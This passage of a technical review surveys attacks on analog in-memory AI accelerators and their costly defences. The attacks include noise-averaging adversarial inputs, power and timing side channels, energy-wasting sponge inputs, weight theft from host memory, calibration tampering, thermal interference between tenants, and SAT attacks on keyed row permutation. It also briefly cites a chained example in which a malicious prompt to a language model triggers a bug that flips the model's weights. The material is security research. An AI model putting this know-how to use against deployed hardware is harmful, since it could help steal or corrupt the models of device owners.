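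This is good evidence that some protection survives when the attacker has the chip, but the comparison has limits. The digital accelerator was a simulation with 4-bit weights, and the chip ran only one network in this test. The attacker also needed detailed measurements from inside the device. The researchers got these from their own software, but an outsider would have to probe the circuits or use a side channel.

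Lammie and colleagues add that inputs designed on one analog chip are specific to that chip, and so not useful for attacking many devices at once. Their main test casts doubt on this, because some inputs designed with a general model of the chip still fooled the physical device. An attacker could target a whole product line by designing inputs the same way and accepting a lower success rate.

### Averaging over the noise

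Attackers have a standard answer to noisy defences, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker stops looking for an input that fools the network on one particular run and looks for one that fools it on average:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(u + r))\right] \approx \max_r \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_m}(u+r))$$

Here $\theta$ is the random state of the hardware, and $k$ is the number of runs the attacker averages. The noise in the estimated gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

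Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and each measurement of it has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A single measurement would have the right sign about 69% of the time. If every pixel were like this, an attack based on single measurements would have 38% of its full effect, by the formula from the 784-pixel example. Averaging 16 measurements would cut the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5, so the sign would be right about 98% of the time and the attack would have 95% of its full effect.

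Lammie and colleagues describe no averaging of this kind, but their attack reduces the noise in two other ways. Fitting the weights to 2,000 inputs removes much of the random error in the weights, and PGD's repeated steps cancel some of the error in individual gradients. Each step still uses recordings from a single noisy run, so their attacker is more capable than a remote one but less capable than one who runs each picture 16 or 100 times at every step. The protection they measured with full access is probably closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker who averages repeated runs would face.

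Sorrentino and colleagues used averaging (EOT) in a model inversion attack on simulated memristors, and device noise barely hindered it. The attack reconstructed typical training images, so the result doesn't show how often averaging would cause a wrong classification on a real chip.

A convincing test would measure how much of the noise's protection remains when an attacker accounts for the noise. *Decoupling the Dual Impact of NISQ Noise on Quantum Adversarial Robustness* sets out such a test for quantum computers, which are also noisy. The test first runs attacks designed on a noise-free model against both the noise-free and noisy versions. It then runs attacks designed to account for the noise, to see whether they restore the original success rate. Nobody seems to have published a full equivalent for a fabricated analog AI chip, with averaging included.

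Randomness can provide real protection, even from attackers who average. *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* describes randomized smoothing, a software method that adds random noise to the input and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The network classifies many noisy copies of a picture and gives the most common answer. If one answer wins a share $p$ of the votes and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than

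$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is about 0.32.

An analog chip's noise alone doesn't provide this guarantee. The formula requires noise of a known size and shape on the input, but a chip's noise arises in its weights and outputs and varies with temperature and age. The method also needs many runs per picture to estimate $p$, which would cancel much of the analog hardware's energy savings.

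### Turning device variation against the chip

Device variation can also help an attacker. Suppose a software network scores the right answer for a particular picture 10 points above the next-best answer, but programming errors on one chip have reduced this margin to 6. An attacker who knows about the errors needs to shift the scores only 60% as much as they would on the software version. They can also search for pictures that the chip already comes close to misclassifying.

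Such an input could be hard to investigate because the owner's digital master copy of the model might classify it correctly.

Lammie and colleagues cite four proposed attacks on resistive memory that exploit its imperfections, including VADER, and note that none had been verified on real analog hardware. An attacker's measurement of programming error also becomes useless when the owner rewrites the array, and drift gradually makes it less accurate.

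Device makers are working to remove the noise that this protection depends on. Lammie and colleagues expect analog chips to become less inherently robust as devices and circuits improve. The charge-domain array that Chen and colleagues measured already has very little random noise, so it may have little of this protection. Lammie and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately add the most useful kinds of noise, with a small loss of accuracy. Designers would then have to test this defence against attackers who average out the noise.

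### Using power readings to choose what to change

An attacker who can't see a chip's weights or outputs may still be able to measure its power consumption. Those measurements reveal the total conductance of each row (see the discussion of private inputs). Merkel studied how an attacker could use these totals to craft adversarial inputs, using a simulated single-layer network on an ideal crossbar.

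He assumes that each weight uses only one cell of its positive and negative pair, with the other close to zero. A row's total conductance is then proportional to the sum of the sizes of its weights, ignoring their signs. This sum limits how strongly the loss can respond to that row's input:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}\right| \le \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y_j} f'(s_j)\right| |w_{ij}|$$

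Here, $s_j$ is the sum from column $j$, $f$ is the function that turns it into the output $\hat y_j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that links input $i$ to that column. A pixel can have much influence only if it has large weights, and even then the effects of its positive and negative weights may cancel.

Merkel compared the row totals with the true sensitivity of each pixel on test images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. A correlation of 1 would mean that the totals predict sensitivity perfectly:

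| Images | Output function | Average correlation for single images | Correlation with sensitivity averaged over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Linear | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Digits | Softmax | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Power readings therefore identify pixels that matter in general, but are much less reliable for a particular picture. Merkel found that changing only the pixel with the largest row total reduced accuracy more than changing a random pixel. Making the pixel brighter generally reduced accuracy more than making it darker.

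The method doesn't extend well to many pixels, because power measurements don't reveal the sign of a weight. The attacker has to guess whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and the chance of guessing right for all $N$ pixels is $(1/2)^N$, or about one in 1,000 for ten pixels. Finding every row total also takes one measurement per input, or 784 for the digit images.

If the attacker can also see the outputs, power readings help them train a copy of the network with fewer queries. Merkel trained the copy to match both the victim's outputs and its power use:

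$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$$

He kept the weight on power, $\lambda$, at or below 0.01 because larger values made the copy fit the power data too closely. He designed FGSM inputs on the copy and tried them on the victim. For digits, using power data as well as outputs lowered the victim's accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points more than using outputs alone. For CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was about 6 points, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

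The advantage also disappears with enough queries. A single linear layer with 784 inputs has 784 unknown weights for each output, so an attacker who sees the exact outputs of 784 independent queries can solve for all of them without measuring power.

Merkel's results are theoretical, as he acknowledges, and deeper networks would be harder to attack because the row-total method directly reveals the importance of inputs only for the first layer. But the method weakens the noise argument in one respect. A real chip's power consumption depends on the cells' actual conductances, including their programming errors. An attacker who took repeated readings would therefore learn something about the individual variation that the noise argument assumes is hidden, though only as one total per row.

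### Inputs that waste energy

Some adversarial inputs, called sponges, increase the energy needed to compute an answer without changing the answer. The owner of a battery-powered sensor would see correct results, but the battery would run down too soon.

The idea began with ordinary networks. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) describes inputs that leave fewer zeros to skip. Spiking networks are a more natural target, because their energy use depends largely on the number of spikes. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, count synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike reaches, and estimate the energy as

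$$E = \text{number of operations} \times \text{energy per operation}$$

For Intel's first Loihi chip, the energy per operation is 23.6 picojoules.

SpikeAttack, an earlier method, starts with an ordinary picture whose pixel brightness sets the rate of the input spikes. It calculates a small change to the picture that makes neurons throughout the network fire more often without changing the final answer. In tests on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet picture collection, it raised the number of spikes by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 and kept the same answer for more than about 95% of pictures.

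Many spiking chips would receive their data from event cameras, which send a brief signal, called an event, only when a pixel gets brighter or darker. SpikeAttack's gradual changes in brightness don't suit such data, because each event is either present or absent. Raptis and Stratigopoulos developed an attack that adds and removes individual events. It raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 on three data sets and left at least 98% of the answers unchanged. But it needs a separate calculation for every input, which may be too slow for a device that classifies a continuous stream.

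Their other attack applies one fixed pattern, calculated in advance in about a minute, to every input. Wherever the pattern contains a 1, it removes an existing event or adds a missing one. This raised the number of operations by only 9% to 24%, but someone who tampers with the sensor's software would have to install the pattern just once. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also suggest using a fixed light in the camera's view. A light can easily add events but can't reliably remove existing ones, so it would only approximate the attack.

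The network that recognises hand gestures is estimated to use about 9 millijoules per classification without an attack, and the largest reported increase under attack is 13.24 millijoules. At one classification a second, a one-watt-hour battery powering only this network would last about 4.6 days normally and 1.9 days with that increase. A fixed pattern that added 24% to the energy use would shorten the battery's life to about 3.7 days.

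These energy figures are all estimates for a digital chip, based on operation counts. The attacks should also work on analog spiking hardware, because each spike drives current through the cells it reaches. The size of the effect would depend on how much power the converters and other circuits use regardless of the input. In both of Raptis and Stratigopoulos's methods, the attacker also knows the network's weights.

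Analog noise would probably hinder this attack less than it hinders misclassification. The attacker only needs to raise the total number of spikes, and random variation in thousands of neurons largely averages out in that total. However, a noisy chip might change its answer more often under attack, and wrong answers could alert the owner.

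## Attacks that combine the digital and analog parts

An attacker may be able to steal an analog chip's weights without measuring the array, because the weights begin as an ordinary file and pass through software, memory and wiring with conventional weaknesses. Software can also cause physical effects, for example when one program heats cells that hold another user's weights. Sensors on a chip can turn physical signals into data that a program can read.

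Nobody seems to have carried out such a combined attack on a complete analog AI system. The evidence comes from digital hardware and simulations, so much of what follows about analog chips is inference.

### From the training file to the cell

Training produces a file of weights. A stolen copy of this file is slightly more accurate than weights measured on the chip, because it contains no programming error. Someone who can change the file can give the chip any weights they like.

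A compiler then prepares the model for the chip. It rounds each weight to a level that a cell can hold, splits it across several cells if necessary, and decides which tile stores which layer. Its output reveals the layout that the Michigan team had to infer from power traces. A malicious compiler could change the weights or choose harmful places for them, as in the spiking Trojan that Raptis and colleagues designed.

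Next, the compiled model passes through the main memory of the host, the ordinary computer that controls the AI chip. Lee, Ashok and colleagues point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) that an attacker with root privileges (full administrative control) on the host can take data from this memory without attacking the chip.

In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) demonstrated this on a digital device, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, whose processor and AI circuits share one memory. Naskar loaded three networks, looked up the physical addresses of their weights and read those addresses from another program. Every byte it read matched the loaded weights. The program needed root privileges but exploited no software flaw. Because Naskar had loaded the networks, the test does not show how hard it would be to find someone else's weights in memory, but root users have many ways to search.

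An attacker who has the device can also read its memory without root access. In a cold-boot attack, they restart the device abnormally or move its memory chips to another machine before the contents fade. RowHammer can flip bits in ordinary memory without physical access.

A bit flipped in a target value before it is written to a non-volatile analog array could cause a lasting error. Checking each cell after writing would not catch it, because the programming circuit would compare the cell with the altered target.

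An attacker with a probe can also read and modify the data and addresses on the bus that connects memory to the chip, according to Lee and colleagues. Stacking the memory in the same package as the chip prevents this.

Inside the chip, firmware (the built-in control software) moves the weights from a buffer to the programming circuit. Attackers have recovered data from similar SRAM buffers after a power cut, though Lee and colleagues note that they did so only on general-purpose processors. The programming circuit may be a better target because it must be able to read individual cells to verify that they were programmed correctly. Malicious firmware could use this ability to copy the whole array. If each cell takes a microsecond to read, copying a 256-by-256 array would take less than 0.07 seconds, and the attacker wouldn't need power traces or statistical analysis.

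A debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip, might provide the same function if the manufacturer leaves it enabled. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on AI systems, lists debug ports among the routes open to someone with physical access, but it does not discuss analog arrays.

Most of this path is used only when the owner loads or updates the model. A non-volatile chip might load its weights once, at the factory, while an SRAM array reloads them at every start. A device that corrects drift by rewriting its cells also needs access to a digital master copy of the weights, and that copy stays exposed throughout the device's life.

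### Calibration data

An analog chip also needs calibration data, such as reference voltages for its ADCs and a correction factor for each column. No source discussed here tests an attack on this data, so its importance for security is inferred from how the chips work.

Reading a chip's correction data would reveal some of its fixed errors, which could help an attacker design adversarial inputs for that chip. Changing the data could alter answers directly. Suppose a classifier's two highest scores are 8.0 and 7.5. Raising the correction factor for the second score's column by 10% turns 7.5 into 8.25 and changes the answer. The model file and the cells are still correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

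Networks can depend heavily on these settings. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the simulated drone crashed much sooner when its ADCs shared reference voltages. An attacker could cause similar harm by overwriting good settings with poor ones.

Calibration data may also be harder to protect than weights. A manufacturer can digitally sign a model once, before shipping it, but the right calibration changes as a chip ages. The chip therefore needs a way to accept new values, and an attacker may be able to use it too.

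### What remains once the weights stay in the array

Naskar proposes a digital chip design that keeps weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypts them in small blocks as they enter the chip. It is meant to stop four kinds of attack. The right-hand column gives an inference about each one for a non-volatile analog array:

| Attack on the digital device | After the weights are in an analog array |
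|---|---|
| Reading the memory chips or the bus | Finds no weights in normal use, but still works during loading and on any stored master copy |
| Using another component's direct memory access to copy decrypted weights from the chip's buffer | Finds no weights in the buffer after loading, but might reach the circuit that reads cells |
| Interrupting a network and running a malicious task before the chip erases the weights | Becomes easier, because the chip keeps the weights permanently |
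| Using a modified or impostor application to obtain the model | Still works during loading, and might give access to the loaded model |

Interrupting the neural network deserves the most attention. In Naskar's design, the hardware erases the decrypted weights before another program can run, and the erasure should take 5 to 10 microseconds. An analog array would have to be reprogrammed after each erasure, so erasing it every time the hardware switches programs is impractical.

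If the next program can send its own inputs to the array and read the results, it can recover the weights by activating one row at a time, or several rows in different combinations if the ADC is too coarse to resolve single weights. With an ideal array of 256 rows, it would need 256 inputs to recover all the weights. Protection has to come from controlling which programs may use the array.

Keeping weights in the analog array does not protect the user's data. Inputs and intermediate results still pass through digital memory, as do the parameters of any layers that run on digital circuits. If a network is too large for the chip and must be loaded in parts, its weights also travel along the exposed path each time the device loads a part.

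Encryption alone does not protect weights from alteration. Naskar's scheme combines each bit of the weights with a bit of a secret stream, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who doesn't know the key can therefore change a weight from 3 to −125 by flipping its top encrypted bit. The scheme has no integrity check, which Naskar calls the most important gap to close before production. The gap would matter more on an analog chip, because an altered weight would stay in the array after the attack ended.

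The design's threat model also excludes power analysis, fault injection and supply-chain tampering. A device could therefore stop all four attacks in the table and still be vulnerable to most physical attacks on analog arrays.

### From repeated writes to a leaked key

A NeuroHammer attack begins with ordinary software instructions that write repeatedly to one resistive cell, heating its neighbours until they switch. In *NVM-Flip*, Staudigl, Thoma and colleagues (2024) studied how the resulting errors could affect a whole computer. They built NVgem5, an extension of the computer simulator gem5 that inserts NeuroHammer's bit flips into main memory and caches made of non-volatile cells. In one simulated attack, a single flipped bit in the cache leaked the secret key a program was using to create RSA signatures.

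A textbook attack on RSA shows how one wrong bit can be enough to reveal a secret key. Many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers, and then combine the halves. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, and the public key consists of their product, 55, and the exponent 3. The correct signature for the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

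If a flipped bit changes the half for 11 from 7 to 6, the signature becomes 28. An attacker who sees it calculates

$$28^3 - 2 = 21{,}950$$

and looks for the largest factor that this number shares with 55. It is 5, one of the secret primes. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but the calculation is still quick.

The simulated attack is harder to carry out than this suggests. Sorrentino and colleagues report that NVgem5 needed more than 40,000 writes to cause a memory fault and that the attacker's data had to be next to the victim's. At an assumed 100 nanoseconds per write, 40,000 writes take only 4 milliseconds, so placing the data next to the victim's is probably harder than making the writes. Memory controllers that spread writes over many cells to limit wear would also hinder the attack.

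NVgem5 uses simplified thresholds and patterns for the flips. *HammerSim* (2026) reports measurements of ordinary memory which suggest that real flips are much less regular. Some regions were far more vulnerable than others, and after a while further hammering produced few new flips. If resistive memory behaves similarly, an attacker would first need to find a weak cell and then get the victim's data stored in it.

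The simulated memory belongs to an ordinary computer, so the leaked key does not directly reveal a neural network's weights. How useful the key is to an attacker depends on what it protects. In Naskar's design, for example, a private RSA key on the device unlocks the key that decrypts the model. That key stays inside a secure part of the chip, but a cheaper device might handle it in main memory.

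### Heating another customer's cells

A program can also interfere with an analog array without writing to it repeatedly. Bommana and colleagues simulated an attacker who is a legitimate customer of a service that divides one resistive-memory chip among several users. The attacker controls their own tiles but cannot reach other users' tiles, data or weights, and tries to generate enough heat to make a neighbour's network fail.

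An array's power depends on its input voltages and conductances, so the attacker can increase either or both. The researchers tried four methods:

- Sending the largest possible inputs to an ordinary network caused no measurable extra heating, because the later layers still received ordinary values.
- A custom network with normal-looking weights added a constant to each layer's output, which kept the inputs high throughout.
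- A network with every weight at its maximum used ordinary images as inputs.
- Combining maximum weights with maximum inputs produced the most heat.

A provider that inspects customers' weights could spot the last two methods. But if the service is designed to hide both weights and inputs from the provider, the provider cannot inspect them, so this privacy feature helps the attacker. Temperature sensors avoid this conflict because they do not require access to anyone's data.

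These are the results of the combined method on a flat chip when the attacker had 80% of the tiles. All three networks classified pictures from CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Victim's network | Victim's tiles | Attacker's tiles | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41 | 164 | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet-40 | 68 | 272 | 86.92% | 17.76% |
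| VGG-8 | 14 | 56 | 85.90% | 81.61% |

VGG-8 may look robust because its chip was heated less. The researchers sized each chip to fit the victim's network, so the attacker had only 56 tiles for heating VGG-8's chip. The temperature rose by about 15 °C, compared with more than 30 °C for the other two networks. In most arrangements, accuracy fell sharply only when the attacker controlled at least half the tiles. Surrounding the victim with two rings of hot tiles also did considerable damage, even with the custom network. Stacked chips were more vulnerable when the victim's layer was farther from the heat sink.

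The simulation probably overstates the damage, at least for some cells. Its model halves a cell's high conductance as the temperature rises from 300 to 400 kelvin and keeps the low conductance constant. On the fabricated chip that Bommana and colleagues used to check the model, the high conductance fell by only 21%, from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, while the low conductance rose from 15 to 20 nanosiemens. However, the model also leaves out the error caused by the rising low conductance.

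### Countering the heat

Bommana and colleagues' defence moves the most important weights from the analog array into a digital circuit. They score each weight $w_i$ as

$$S_i = H_{ii}\, w_i^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the network's loss curves as that weight changes. A high score means that losing the weight would do a lot of harm. The array stores zero in place of each chosen weight, and a digital circuit adds the missing amount to the column's result. If the original value was 145, for example, the circuit adds 145 whenever the input bit is 1.

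Protecting the top 10% of weights in each layer restored accuracy to within 1% to 2% of normal in nearly all cases and used about 6% more energy. The digital circuit adds 12.2% to the chip's area, but a chip may already have one to compensate for faulty cells. The defence did not restore DenseNet-40's accuracy when the attacker held 80% of the tiles and the temperature rose by more than 40 °C.

The researchers therefore add temperature sensors that trigger an alarm when the temperature rises by 25 °C, roughly the limit of what the digital circuit can correct. A lower threshold could trigger false alarms when honest customers run demanding networks. The researchers also advise providers not to surround one customer's tiles with another's, and to limit shared chips to around 100 to 150 tiles.

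As a side effect, the compensation memory holds the most important weights as ordinary digital numbers. An attacker who could read or change this memory could copy or alter those weights without having to attack the analog hardware.

### Measuring power from inside the chip

Recording a power trace normally requires a probe, but a circuit on the same chip can sometimes do the job. Circuits on a chip share supply wiring, so when one draws more current, the voltage at the others falls slightly. The drop is approximately

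$$V_{\text{drop}} = IR + L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

where $I$ is the current and $R$ and $L$ are the resistance and inductance of the wiring. Logic gates slow down when their voltage falls. A time-to-digital converter exploits this by sending a signal down a long chain of gates and counting how many it passes in a fixed time. A lower count means that other circuits are busier.

In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) put such a sensor on an FPGA that was also running NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design. Their attacker rents part of the FPGA and can build circuits there but cannot touch the board or the victim's circuit. They ran 160 randomly generated networks of 2 to 16 layers and recorded about 2,700 training traces of each. They then trained another network to turn a trace into a list of the layers that produced it.

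After this preparation, one trace was enough to identify a network's layers with an error rate below 1%. The attack does not recover the network's weights, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

The error rate may be lower than a real attacker would get. The researchers describe collecting test traces from each of the 160 training networks, and identifying a familiar network is easier than working out a new one. They also used a script on the board to start the sensor and the victim's network together, whereas a real attacker would have to detect the start from the trace.

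Sapui also used on-chip time-to-digital converters to attack a hyperdimensional classifier on an FPGA. Both targets were digital. Most analog chips do not let customers build their own circuits, so an attacker could not add this kind of sensor. However, Lee and colleagues note that attackers have measured power remotely through software interfaces meant for power monitoring, and an analog chip could have such an interface.

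An analog chip's own ADCs might also serve as sensors. A customer could send constant inputs to their own tile and look for small changes in the results as other tiles become busy. This is speculation, and a well-regulated power supply might hide the changes. The measurement would also mix the activity of many columns, so it would be better for revealing a network's layers than its individual weights.

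### Timing reads from phase-change memory

Some memories leak information through their response times. Chowdhuryy, Ewetz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Characterizing Side Channels Exploiting Phase Change Memories*, simulated a computer whose main memory stores two bits in each phase-change cell. Reading the high bit takes 28 nanoseconds, and reading the low bit takes 48 nanoseconds because it needs more comparisons. To save time, some designs put whole blocks of data in the high bits and others in the low bits. A program's running time then depends partly on which blocks it reads.

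The R-SAW attack uses this to recover AES keys. Some software versions of AES look up values in tables, and the secret key affects which entries they read. The attacker first runs 30 million encryptions on their own machine to learn how the share of slow reads varies with each byte of the key. They then time 128,000 encryptions on the victim's machine and choose the key bytes that best match. Over 4,000 simulated keys, the attack was 98.5% accurate. It needs only a program on the same machine, or a service that performs encryptions on request.

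A second version of the attack works out how many 1s an RSA exponent contains, with 93% accuracy. For a random 2,048-bit exponent, the count provides only about 6.5 bits of information, so the attacker would still be far from knowing the key.

Neither version recovers a network's weights, and timing is poorly suited to doing so. Lee and colleagues explain that AI accelerators usually follow a fixed schedule regardless of the data, so timing mostly reveals coarse features such as how long each layer takes. An analog array also reads all its active cells at once. Timing could still threaten an analog system indirectly. If its processor used phase-change main memory and decrypted the model in software with lookup tables, an attacker might time the decryption, recover the key and decrypt a stolen model file. A dedicated AES circuit without lookup tables would block this route.

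### Weights trained to leak

Whoever trains a network can make its answers easier to spy on. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyers and colleagues in which maliciously trained weights made an FPGA's power use follow the network's answers more closely, so an attacker could infer the answers remotely from power traces. The attack needed no extra hardware, so inspecting the chip for a Trojan would not reveal it.

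Nobody seems to have tried this on an analog array, but arrays that store each weight as a pair of conductances would offer another way to do it. The result depends on the difference between the two conductances, while the power depends on their sum. A weight of 40 microsiemens could be stored as 50 minus 10 or as 70 minus 30. At 0.2 V, the first pair uses 2.4 microwatts and the second uses 4 microwatts.

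A malicious compiler could choose high-power conductance pairs for a row that is active mainly when the input belongs to one category. The chip's power would then rise whenever that category appeared. On an ideal array, the outputs would stay the same, so neither an accuracy test nor a check of the original model file would reveal the change. Requiring one conductance in each pair to be as low as possible would remove this choice. The owner could enforce that rule by checking the compiled file, provided the checking software was not also compromised.

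### A hypothetical chain

Banerjee and colleagues argue that combining attacks can make each one more realistic, because one attack provides the access that the next needs. In their example, a malicious prompt to a language model triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated memory accesses that flip bits in the model's weights.

A similar chain might affect a security camera with a non-volatile analog chip. Each step below is hypothetical for this system:

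| Step | Access needed | Control that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a program on the camera | A network connection and an unpatched flaw | Prompt updates |
| Gain root privileges | Control of that program | Strict isolation between programs |
| Read the model and calibration data | Root, with both unprotected in memory | Decrypting them only inside the AI chip |
| Write altered weights or calibration values | Root and use of the programming function | A programming circuit that accepts only authenticated data |
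| Show the camera an object that it now misclassifies | A place in the camera's view | Comparing some answers with a trusted digital copy of the network |

The attacker needs neither a laser nor any knowledge of the chip's power use. The altered weights stay in the analog array, so an owner who discovers the break-in might reinstall all the camera's software without removing them. A full repair would also require reprogramming the cells and recalibrating the chip.

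Authentication at the programming circuit looks like the most useful control here, because it could still work after the attacker has root access. It would have to cover calibration data as well as weights, and the attacker must not be able to obtain the key that authorises updates. It would not stop the attacker from copying the model in the previous step.

### When the attacker needs the device

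An attacker needs physical access when the attack requires their own equipment on or near the hardware, as with probing a bus, measuring current at the supply pins, recording faint light from transistors or firing a laser at cells. *DExiM* also requires someone to connect instruments, although its method leaves the chip intact. It measures impedance, the way a circuit responds to an electrical signal, through the power wiring of commercial resistive, ferroelectric and magnetic memories. The measurements varied with the number of 1s in the stored data.

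An attacker does not need physical access to the device if software can make the chip produce the disturbance or take the measurement. Examples include heating a neighbour's cells, sensing power from inside an FPGA, and hammering a resistive memory if the attacker's program can write to the right cells. The program usually has to run on the same chip or computer as the target, and these attacks tend to achieve less than a laboratory attack. For example, MERCURY recovers a model's layers but not their weights, and the heating attack lowers accuracy without forcing a particular wrong answer.

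Reading the model from host memory is an exception, because an attacker with root access can remotely make an exact copy and would not need to measure the array.

A profiling attack may require physical access only to a copy of the victim's chip. An attacker could buy a copy, profile it, and then attack the victim's chip through a remote sensor. Differences between analog chips would make this less reliable, though the attacker could profile several copies.

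The few analog products described earlier are mostly for cameras, laptops and workstations, where one owner normally controls the whole chip. Attacks by another customer on the same array are therefore mainly a concern for future shared services. Companies that sell analog devices face a more immediate threat from buyers who want to copy the model, because a buyer physically possesses the device and may also be able to get root access.

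## Defences and their costs

Encryption can protect the model file and the weights on their way to the chip, but an analog array computes directly with the conductances in its cells, so encrypting those conductances would give wrong results. *PUFiM* attributes the model-leakage risk of in-memory computing to this need to store weights unencrypted.

Naskar's digital design decrypts weights just before it uses them. To do the same, an analog array would have to rewrite its cells each time, which is slow and wears out many kinds of memory.

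Designers have developed several kinds of protection. Hiding makes power consumption depend less on the data. Masking uses random numbers to split a secret value into parts, none of which reveals the value on its own. Obfuscation stores the weights in a secret arrangement that only the right key can undo. Detection warns the owner of an attack, for example through optical checksums or temperature sensors, but keeps nothing secret.

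### Decrypting during the multiplication

Some designs combine decryption with the array's own arithmetic. Shao, Fu and colleagues, in *IMCE*, store each one-bit weight in two ferroelectric transistors, a type of non-volatile memory cell. They encrypt the weight $W$ with a key bit $K$ using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. One cell holds the encrypted bit $E = K \oplus W$ and the other holds its opposite, $\bar{E}$. The key bit then decides which cell receives the input $x$:

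$$x K \bar{E} + x \bar{K} E = x\,(K \oplus E) = x W$$

For a weight of 1 and a key bit of 1, the encrypted bit is 0 and its opposite is 1. The key bit sends the input to the cell that holds 1, which conducts, so the column receives the correct current. The wrong key bit would send the input to the other cell, and almost no current would flow.

Ovy, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss*, say that all earlier schemes for XOR encryption inside memory needed twice as many cells, a 100% area penalty. Their design needs only one transistor per bit, because the key sets the direction in which current can flow through the cell. For a 128-by-128 array, they calculate that it encrypts about 45 times as fast as AES and decrypts about 14 times as fast. In a test on a fabricated eight-by-six array, they recovered every stored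 bit correctly, but the test did not include multiplication.

In the design by Shao and colleagues, all the weights in a row share one key bit because they share an input. This is a serious weakness if an attacker can read the cells. Combining the encrypted bits from two columns cancels the key:

$$(K \oplus W_1) \oplus (K \oplus W_2) = W_1 \oplus W_2$$

The attacker now knows which weights in the row match and only has to work out whether to flip the whole row. In a 256-by-256 array of one-bit weights, 256 unknown bits, one per row, would protect 65,536 weights.

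This kind of encryption also doesn't protect a chip while it is running with the right key. The currents that reach the ADCs are the correct sums, so an attacker who can read the ADCs can still recover the weights. The scheme mainly protects a chip that a thief has switched off and taken apart.

### Shuffled rows and watermark columns

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes a Keyed Permutor, a circuit between the inputs and the rows. With the right key, it sends each input to the row that holds its weights. An attacker without the key can still read the weights from the cells, but can't tell which input each row belongs to.

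The circuit rearranges rows in groups of three and has about $2^{109}$ possible keys. This is consistent with a crossbar of 128 rows, which would have 42 groups of three and two rows left over. Each group has six possible orders, which gives $6^{42} \approx 2^{108.6}$ keys.

Rahman and Burleson also add two watermark columns, which contain a fixed pattern instead of weights. The owner can check for this pattern in a rival's chip by measuring the currents it produces, and a match is evidence of copying. To make the columns hard to find, designers can place them anywhere in the array and give them dummy activity. But watermarks don't prevent theft, and a copy trained on the chip's outputs would not contain them.

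In circuit simulations of a 256-by-128 array, the two mechanisms increased delay by 5.5% and power by 9.8%, and reduced the column current by 8.8%. The Permutor adds 2.34% more transistors to a 128-by-128 array. Rahman and Burleson used preset weights instead of a trained network, so the simulations do not show how the lower current would affect accuracy.

The number of keys is a poor measure of security if the attacker also has a working chip. In the earlier two-by-two crossbar, the first row holds 50 and 10 microsiemens and the second holds 20 and 20. Suppose an attacker has read these values but does not know whether the Permutor swaps the rows. They put 0.2 V on the first input and nothing on the second. A current of 10 microamperes in the first column means the rows are in their original order, and 4 microamperes means they are swapped. For 128 rows, 128 such measurements would reveal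 the whole arrangement, unless some rows are identical.

This shortcut requires control over individual inputs and access to the column results. An attacker with both doesn't need to read the cells, because the measurements already give the weights in the right order. The Permutor also doesn't hide row totals from power analysis, since each input still drives the same set of weights.

### How a solver finds a fixed key

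An attacker who sees less of the chip's workings can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Chip designers know the method from logic locking, in which a digital circuit works correctly only with a secret key. Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2021), in *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces*, call the SAT attack a turning point for that field. The attacker needs a description of the protected circuit and a working chip that contains the key. The attack then runs as follows:

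1. Write the circuit as a set of logical conditions, with the key bits as unknowns.
2. Ask the solver for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. This is called a distinguishing input.
3. Run that input on the working chip and record the output.
4. Add the result as a new condition, which rules out every key that would have given a different output.
5. Repeat until no distinguishing input exists. Any key that still fits will make the circuit behave correctly on every input.

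In the two-by-two example, 0.2 V on the first input alone is a distinguishing input. Applying 0.1 V to both inputs doesn't distinguish the keys, because the first column carries 7 microamperes in either order. Zhong and Guin explain that the solver learns new relations between key bits in each round. It can therefore rule out enormous numbers of keys at once. Testing $2^{109}$ keys one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about 20 million billion years.

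*CiMSAT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used SAT analysis to attack defences for in-memory computing. The Keyed Permutor appeared a year later, and Rahman and Burleson report no solver attack on it. Its key is fixed between updates and its structure is regular, so it looks like a suitable target for one. Rahman and Burleson recommend changing the key periodically, but this would mean rewriting the array in a new order. It also wouldn't help once a thief has recovered a complete set of weights, because an old copy of the model still works.

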